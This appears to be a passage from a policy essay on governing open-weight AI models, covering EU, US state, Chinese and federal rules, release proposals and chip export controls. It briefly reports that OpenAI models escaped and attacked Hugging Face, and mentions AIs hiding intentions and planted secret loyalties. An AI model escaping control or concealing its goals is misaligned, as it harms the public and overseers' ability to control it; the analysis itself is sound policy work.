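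The exemption rests on the assumption that people who can download and examine a model need less documentation about it. This is partly true. A company can test a downloaded model for itself, but it can't tell from the weights what data the developer used, so the Act sensibly still requires the developer to publish a summary of that data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The duties for these models are meant to prevent harm, and being able to examine a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous.

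A smaller difference is that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the law, stops requiring a company to guard a model's weights once the company has published them, because anyone can already get them.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, but not its duties for general-purpose models.

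Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is well over the threshold for systemic risk and that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 is below it. Moonshot would therefore have to meet the stricter duties for Kimi K2.5 only if the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

### California and New York

California and New York have similar laws, both of which use training compute and revenue as triggers. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the New York law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the developer. Its heavier duties apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law also covers foreign companies whose models operate in New York.

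Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Larger developers must also publish a safety plan. In New York, the plan must explain how the company protects unpublished weights, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will add independent audits in January.

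Large developers must also send each state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York currently requires them every three months. This duty matters to the first-mover argument because it covers models that a company has not released, whereas the EU's Act applies mainly to models on the market. But the summaries are the company's own assessments. The public may also learn little from the New York system. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

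Neither California's law nor New York's exempts open models. California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, which covers releasing its weights. Some duties mean much less for an open model, though. New York counts the theft of weights as a critical incident if it leads to death or injury, but weights that are free to download can't be stolen. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the company has reason to believe that an incident has happened. A closed developer may see an attack in its own records, while the developer of a downloaded model might hear of it from the victim or not hear of it at all.

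New York has set up an office called DIGIT to run the system, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' safety plans. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). At that rate, the company earns $3 million in about 24 minutes. A European fine of 3% on the same revenue would be nearly $2 billion.

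Neither state requires a licence before release. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is considering amending the law to require a way to shut down an advanced model in an emergency. Such a switch would not work on downloaded copies.

### China

China has no single AI law. Its main rules for language models, from 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies must register their systems and, if the service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content, especially political content, and puts much less weight on whether a model could help someone attack a computer network. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material.

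These duties fall on whoever runs the service. A firm that builds a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights is running a service, but a company that only uploads the weights probably isn't. A Chinese developer can therefore publish a model abroad with little formal scrutiny of its dangerous abilities.

China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees regard this as a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Doing so would limit open release to preserve a lead, which is close to what the first-mover argument predicts a leading country would do.

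### The American order of June 2026

No US federal law requires developers to test a model before release. CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, relies on voluntary agreements with five companies. These are Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was meant to make such testing more regular. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can help choose those partners.

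The scheme is entirely voluntary. It covers models based on their measured ability, not on compute thresholds like those in Europe, California and New York, but the order directs agencies to measure only hacking ability. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, or between American and foreign ones.

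### The framework that nobody outside can read

The distinction came two months later, on 4 August, when officials showed a group of companies the framework that puts the order into practice. They did not plan to publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that it had not been released, and it was still secret in mid-October.

Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. The framework also says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon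 and Haslett, Politico, 2026) cites three people who confirmed the exemption.

Axios also reports that during the 30 days, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed records of who used it. The framework would therefore restrict the private use that the first-mover argument is about, but for a month at most. A company could avoid the restriction by not submitting the model, or by having no plans to release it.

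No published official text explains how the government treats Chinese open models. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* cites a Bloomberg report that officials told American companies these models would not be subject to testing. This follows from the leaked definition, which excludes every open model. Including them in a voluntary scheme would also have been hard. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models like Kimi K3.

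Open-weight models may lose their exemption. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to these models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

The government has since made a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce these promises, which Trump called "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that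 the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards by 31 January.

The Accord covers Meta and Nvidia, whose open-weight models the August framework leaves out. But the companies promised to monitor models in use, which they can't do for downloaded copies.

### What Washington does about Chinese open models

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. The Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported at the time that the United States had no detailed safety standards to apply.

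The administration has considered several other measures. One would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Another would put more Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. By mid-October, the administration had not added any developers in response to distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The list mainly controls what Americans send to a company. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on it, and Americans can still download its models.

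The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 27 August, would direct the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from adopting American open models and to promote their use. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, weak protection of personal data, poor safeguards against misuse and help with chemical or biological weapons. It would then publish its findings and compare the models with American ones. A press release from the sponsor's office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), does not mention any ban on Chinese models or any duty for developers to test their models.

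The bill passed a subcommittee on 1 September, but it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress meets in January. In *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* accused the bill of double standards because it promotes American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper has its own interest in the matter, but the complaint is fair on safety, since someone who wanted help with a weapon could use an American open model just as easily.

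The government doesn't need a new law, or the developer's permission, to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI has already tested Kimi K3. An article in Just Security argues that the government should test such models regularly and publish the results, because Chinese developers, unlike American ones, don't test their models rigorously or document them in detail.

### One model, released twice

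To compare the regimes, suppose an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion has trained a new model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier calculation. The model is as good at hacking as any in the world. The company could sell access to it or publish its weights under a free licence.

| Regime | Closed release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | All duties, including testing and incident reports | The same, except that the company need not guard weights it has published |
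| California and New York | Safety plan, release report, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The same, but the company cannot see most incidents |
| China | Registration and, usually, a security assessment before a public launch there | Probably nothing for the download, but public services built on it must register |
| US framework of August 2026 | Voluntary government testing for up to 30 days | Nothing |

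Openness makes the most difference in the last row, which covers the American framework. The written rules in Europe and the two states treat the releases almost alike. The American framework is the only scheme in the table built around government tests of hacking ability before release, and the model is exempt solely because the company publishes its weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software at a comparable level. The committee adds that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A framework like the one in the leaks would have covered Mythos Preview but not Zhipu's model.

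According to press accounts, competition with China is the likely reason for the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese models. Both concerns are reasonable, but a short test would do little to hinder competition with China or among AI companies. A 30-day wait would have increased the lag of Amazon's Ergo at release from 175 days to 205, or fewer if Amazon had used the time to prepare the launch.

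A better reason is that tests of closed models give defenders some warning of what open models will be able to do months later. That warning would disappear if the leading developer published its best system immediately, as supporters of the first-mover argument want. The framework would also exclude that system because it is open.

Officials could still download the model and test it afterwards, but by then nobody could withdraw it. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, and the framework has this backwards.

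If a Chinese company trained an equally capable open-weight model with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the estimate for Kimi K2.5, the model would fall below the thresholds in Europe, California and New York. The company would owe nothing in the United States. In Europe, it would owe only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, unless the Commission designated the model.

The American company could also keep its model for internal use only. The federal framework would not apply, because it is a test before release, and neither would most of the EU's duties. California and New York would still receive the company's own summaries of the risks from internal use. Those summaries would be the main safeguard in the case that most worries supporters of the first-mover argument.

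Congress may change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only weaker state laws. A June draft by two of the same legislators would have stopped states from regulating frontier model development at all, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Democrats won both houses in November, which makes the stricter version more likely to advance.

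### Whether the rules favour the largest companies

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He argues that the company uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open models. He wrote that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". He expects a federal regulator to leave developers waiting for approval while China moves ahead without such a regulator.

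In August, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", and no evidence for it has appeared beyond Baker's account.

Sacks's economic point is sound but limited. Testing and paperwork cost about the same for a large company as for a smaller one with a similar model. If they cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on them, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%.

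Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the laws it supports exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or cover only the most capable models. The New York law fits this description, since a start-up with a small model has no obligations under it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers such thresholds the right structure. But it doesn't want AI laboratories to set them alone, because the effect of the rules depends on where the thresholds are set.

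These exemptions protect small developers, but most of the strongest open-weight models come from large ones. If Anthropic got the mandatory tests it wants, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Moonshot would probably all have to take them, and the same test would be harder for them to pass. Anthropic could fix Fable by adding a classifier, but a company that publishes weights can't rely on one, because users can leave it out. The company would have to make the model itself safe, which is much harder, or not release it.

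A rule that treats everyone alike would still stop more open releases than closed ones, which would benefit companies that sell closed models. Whether this is regulatory capture depends on how dangerous the blocked models are. If a model would help someone attack a hospital, the extra difficulty of releasing it openly reflects a real difference in risk. If the test is too cautious, the public loses a useful model and gets little safety in return. Anthropic gains either way, so its support for the rule isn't good evidence of whether the rule is justified or too cautious.

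Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests of models every six months and let the state's attorney general seek penalties. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those requirements. This is slight evidence that the companies weren't both simply trying to raise their rivals' costs, since they should then have preferred the same bill. The stricter bill would also have inconvenienced Anthropic, though Sacks could answer that Anthropic could afford it.

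Some critics also see a risk of capture in the present voluntary system. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller laboratories complained about the unpublished framework, and the public doesn't know which "trusted partners" will get the strongest models early. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large laboratory can prepare its next model for a test it has discussed with officials, while a newcomer has to guess what the test involves. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the test itself, but none to hide how the programme works. Publishing the rest would let outsiders see whom the thresholds cover and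 notice if later changes to them favoured the companies already in the programme.

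## Proposals for releasing powerful models under government oversight

Several proposals would let developers publish powerful models, but only after somebody has tested them. To answer the first-mover argument, a proposal has to end the first possessor's exclusive control of its system without giving criminals much help. Most proposals achieve one of these two goals much better than the other.

### The case for openness at the frontier

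By August 2025, OpenAI and Meta were both moving towards publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. Brooks, a guest commentator, objects to this practice in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Brooks argues that if AI becomes as necessary as electricity, businesses and public agencies would have to rent models they could not inspect or adapt from a few companies, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism". A hospital that has the weights can look for hidden faults before it relies on the model and keep its patients' records to itself.

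Brooks points out that developers are not the only people who can prevent misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, and a fraudster has to move money through a bank. Governments can intervene at either step, whichever model the criminal used. Brooks argues that they should restrict a model only on good evidence, because confidence in a risk estimate matters as well as the probability and severity of the harm.

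In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian (2026) adds that a developer can cut off only its own customers, because its power to do so comes from its contract with them. Criminals can turn to the two million open models already on Hugging Face, and most developers of the strongest open models are outside the US government's reach.

Brooks would let governments require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or AISI, and write down their reasons for releasing the model. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. A bad result would not automatically stop a release, but officials could restrict a model if its risk was unacceptable and no cheaper measure would reduce that risk enough.

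Under this plan, a leading developer that published its model would lose exclusive control of it. But Brooks wants governments to permit open release, not require it, so a company that hoped to dominate everyone else could keep its system private.

The evidence on misuse has also changed since Brooks wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. The models on Hugging Face are months behind the best closed models, so publishing a frontier model would give criminals a more capable model than any they can download today.

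Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI #179 Part 2* that some supporters of open models want a law that never blocks an open release and also prevents catastrophes. No law can do both. Brooks avoids this contradiction by allowing restrictions as a last resort, but then somebody has to decide when a model is too dangerous.

### Tiers of access

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that government bodies such as AISI set the thresholds for danger and publish the testing methods. A developer could then make a "safety case", made up of a precise claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For example, the developer might claim that a novice could not make a known virus with the model's help, and support this with a laboratory trial of a version that no longer refuses requests.

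Anyone could download most models. Only researchers with verified credentials could download a model that was above the threshold but valuable to science, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could use the model on controlled computers without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to share in any of these ways, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

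A model that failed its tests would get a more restricted release or none. This would limit misuse, but the most powerful systems would face the tightest restrictions, so a superintelligent one would probably stay with its developer.

Restricted downloads also work only if every recipient keeps the weights private. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to copy.

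### A framework from a Chinese developer

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in 2026 leaves the release decision with the developer. It is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. The developer sorts each model into a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model, should release a yellow one in stages or to selected users, and suspends the release of a red one until it has reassessed the risk.

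The developer has to judge the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, and auditors need full access to the model to check this. The developer then weighs society's ability to cope against what the model can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it. A model could move from red to yellow if, for example, DNA companies began to screen all their orders. Because nobody can monitor downloaded copies, an open model counts as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

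Tse and colleagues want the most thorough tests and outside audits for open models that would surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks for models well below that level. This would spare small developers much of the cost. But if a published model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't recall it, and websites, users and defenders have to limit the damage.

Z.ai had already tried a staged release. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew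 of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

Two weeks gave defenders little time to repair their systems. Once Z.ai released the weights, it no longer had exclusive access to GLM-5.3 and could not control its misuse. Under its own framework, Z.ai would also choose the model's zone, and a company that needs the publicity or income from a release has a reason to choose the green zone.

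Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, proposes a similar path in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It would release a model to a small group of users first and widen access as evidence came in. At one stage, customers could train the model further on the company's computers without receiving the weights, so the company could watch for misuse and cut off their access. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should be required to move a model from one stage to the next.

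### Antitrust protection in return for open models

American laboratories want to work together against hackers and distillation by Chinese companies. Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, makes this risky. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to keep the law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security.

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that any laboratory that claims antitrust protection should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

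The main aim of these proposals is to compete with China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The memo also cites CAISI's 2025 tests, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. That difference matters to a business whose customers might try to trick its chatbot, but much less when a criminal has the model's weights and can train it to stop refusing.

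Unlike Brooks's plan, the trade would require participating companies to publish models. But these open models would compete "beneath the frontier", so each laboratory could keep its best system private. A company close to superintelligence could also refuse the trade, since antitrust protection would be worth little to it compared with superintelligence. The trade would probably do more to lower prices than to stop a first possessor.

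Releasing the models could add little misuse if they were only slightly better than Chinese ones that people can already download. According to the memo, however, the range of suitable models is narrow, because a model has to be good enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratory's intellectual property.

A model that failed its evaluation would stay closed. If the laboratory still kept its antitrust protection, it could gain from failing, because it would be protected without having to release the model. If it lost the protection, it would have a strong reason to press the evaluator for a pass. The evaluator would therefore need to be independent of the laboratory's funding as well as its management.

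It would also need enough staff and the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a different proposal, under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release but could not block one. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would have little effect until CAISI could test every model on time.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests a stricter rule, under which both open and closed models could be barred from the American market unless they passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The rule makes the consequence of failing clear, but it doesn't require developers whose models pass to share anything.

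### Access for vetted organisations

A developer can also let other organisations use a dangerous model without giving them the weights. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

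Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* gives the best argument for this arrangement. Some officials say that good people need the same model as bad people. Mowshowitz replies that this is already a bad situation and policy should give defenders a better model than attackers have. Vetted access can do that as long as the weights stay private, and the developer can watch for misuse.

This approach does less to reduce the developer's exclusive control over the model. About 200 organisations could use Mythos, but Anthropic chose them, could cut them off, and kept the weights. Organisations without access had to wait for others to repair the software they used. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that several independent institutions share the decision about who can use the strongest systems, which would leave the developer with less power.

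### Publishing last year's model

Delayed release would eventually give everybody the weights. For example, if a law required developers to publish each frontier model's weights 12 months after they first sold it, a company that put a new model on sale in January 2027 would have to publish its weights in January 2028.

Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, by January 2028 the company's newest model would be about 3.3 times as capable as its published model in software development (2^(12/7)) and 5.3 times as capable in cybersecurity (2^(12/5)). Researchers often measure capability by how long a task would take a human expert. If the published model could complete an attack that would take an expert 20 hours, the newest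 could complete one that would take about 106 hours.

The public would have the older model permanently, but it might not be the best one available. Open-weight models currently trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If that continued, people could already download models from other developers that matched the closed models of June to September 2027. The law would then add little to misuse or to the public's power. It would matter more if those developers stopped publishing their models, as Meta did for a time and as China has reportedly considered making its companies do. Outsiders could also search the older model for faults that its successors might share.

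Defenders could use the model through the company's service during the 12 months. The table compares different delays, assuming that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months.

| Delay | Newest model's hacking ability compared with the published one | Flaws still unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 90% |
| 6 months | 2.3 times | 25% |
| 12 months | 5.3 times | 6% |
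| 24 months | 28 times | 0.4% |

A longer delay gives defenders more time but leaves the developer further ahead. The repair rate is an assumption, and organisations with old equipment would repair flaws more slowly. If they repaired half of their flaws each year, half would remain when the weights were released.

The real delay also depends on when the law starts counting. If the company used the model internally for three months before selling it, the real delay would be 15 months and the gap in hacking ability would be eightfold. A company that never sold the model would never have to publish it. To deal with the first-mover argument, the law would have to count from the day the company finished training the model, and officials would need to know when that was.

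Even then, 12 months might be too long. In Sytsma's simulations, a 12-month head start led to a 100-fold income gap in about half of the runs. Those figures depend heavily on his assumptions, but if a superintelligence could give its owner lasting power within months, a rule that opens it a year later would probably do little to prevent that.

### Inspection without publication

Outsiders can learn much about a system without free use of it. Thinking Machines wants to give vetted safety researchers "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings, and compares this to crash-testing a car. In 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, similarly recommended that the government enable independent researchers to study certain closed models and set official criteria for deciding which models need tests before their weights become public.

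*Position* (2025) proposes that laboratories publish small "analog" versions of their frontier models. Safety methods developed on small models often work on large ones, so many more researchers could contribute while the full model stayed private. But the small version would not reveal problems present only in the large one, such as a secret loyalty that a company head had planted there.

Inspection allows very little misuse if the inspectors keep the weights secure. The developer would still be the only one able to use the system for its own ends, but it could no longer be sure of hiding what the system could do or whom it served. This would weaken premise 3, that a private holder answers to nobody, provided the inspectors could examine unreleased models and someone had the power to act on their findings.

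### Public or international ownership

A government could also build or take over the system. This would end a private company's exclusive control and keep the weights away from criminals, but it would give the system to an institution that already has an army. Supporters of international ownership hope to avoid this by sharing control among countries. Some want a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states run together.

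According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a looser international system, led by the United States, in which at least Western governments would cooperate on shared standards in return for shared access to the technology. He has suggested starting with the G7, which does not include China. In July 2026 Xi Jinping inaugurated a separate World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries (Hindustan Times, *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*). If each bloc shared AI only among its own members, the two would still compete for supremacy.

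Shared ownership would also need protection against the strongest member. Most of the world's AI chips since 2022 have gone to the United States, so an American government might be able to seize a joint system that ran there. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Governments could instead support open models without owning a superintelligence. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The *Hindustan Times* article calls for the country to build the most capable open-weight model, with its dangerous abilities removed before release. Such a model would help people who now depend on Chinese models, but developers don't yet know how to remove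 the ability to hack without also removing the ability to program.

### Whether to wait for a first disaster

Most of these proposals would have governments or developers act before open models cause a major disaster. Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten essay that it is better to wait in the case of open weights. He thinks the public resents paying to prevent a disaster but demands action after one, so people who want restrictions should save their political influence for dangers that would give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hid its intentions until it could win.

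Alexander thinks crime with open-weight models is different. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments would ban open weights, or defenders might cope and the public would keep the benefits. He expects biological attacks to give a warning too, because AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an anthrax attack that killed two people instead of one would make the government act.

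He concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a catastrophic one. A rough calculation shows how much the rarity of attacks matters. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each took five months, the figure Fist and colleagues give for cybersecurity, they would take 45 months in total. The chance of no attempt in that time would be 2% if attempts came at random about once a year, and 47% if they came about once every five years.

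Nobody knows whether the danger from biological attacks will grow at that rate, or even grow steadily. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone will alarm governments in time.

The evidence from hacking is mixed so far. Days after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, were responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes a campaign group that called the attack a "warning shot". Alexander counts the incident as support for his view of politics. But the testing framework that officials showed companies the next month was voluntary and left out open models. The attack did limited damage and came from closed models, so it isn't a good test of how governments would respond to a disaster caused by an open one.

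The Center for AI Safety also warns that AI abilities are advancing much faster than computer security, which may take years to catch up. A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases, but criminals would keep every model published before the ban, including the one that caused the disaster, and could give those models better tools. Waiting is therefore a reasonable gamble only if the models public by then could do limited harm at most.

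Alexander's argument also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead. He thinks that if the closed models are safe, they can use that time to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. Publishing the first superintelligence immediately would remove that lead. It would also create the kind of danger where Alexander thinks it would be foolish to wait.

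## Whether rules on open models can be enforced

Any rule on open models, including the ban that Alexander thinks might follow a disaster, is easier to enforce before a model is published than after. A developer first has to obtain thousands of chips, train the model and decide to publish it, and governments have far more control over those steps than over the copying of files. Opponents often say that no government can enforce such rules because anyone can copy a file, but that objection applies only once the model has been published.

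Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic worked because Fable ran on computers Anthropic controlled. A similar order to Moonshot would not have affected copies of Kimi K3 people had already downloaded.

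### Chips and rented computers

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control because they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Anthropic argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build more powerful models than the United States, so it depends on American chips.

American policy on selling advanced AI chips to China has wavered. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Smugglers also get chips past US export controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips recently turned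 up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

For several years Chinese companies could also rent computing time on advanced chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an American rule of October 2023 banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented computing time to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of American AI chips.

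A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one. The exporter has to find out who owns the data centre's customers, and chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and says that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

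The rule may not survive a challenge in court. The department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that the department had asked Congress for a law extending its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The department now maintains that the 2023 rule banned such rentals all along.

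The controls seem to slow Chinese developers. People familiar with the companies' plans told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Z.ai has adapted in the meantime by releasing a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, matches models three or four times its size.

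Chip controls restrict training much more than use. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them can hold one copy of Kimi K3. A Chinese company could rent enough chips to run dozens of copies without reaching the limit, and a criminal gang that needs one copy would stay far below it.

### Training, copying and publication

A government can also regulate training on its own territory. Training takes large data centres with known owners, so officials can find out who is doing it and require the developer to notify them or submit to tests. The government has only indirect influence over foreign developers, mainly through controls on chips and measures against distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its answers.

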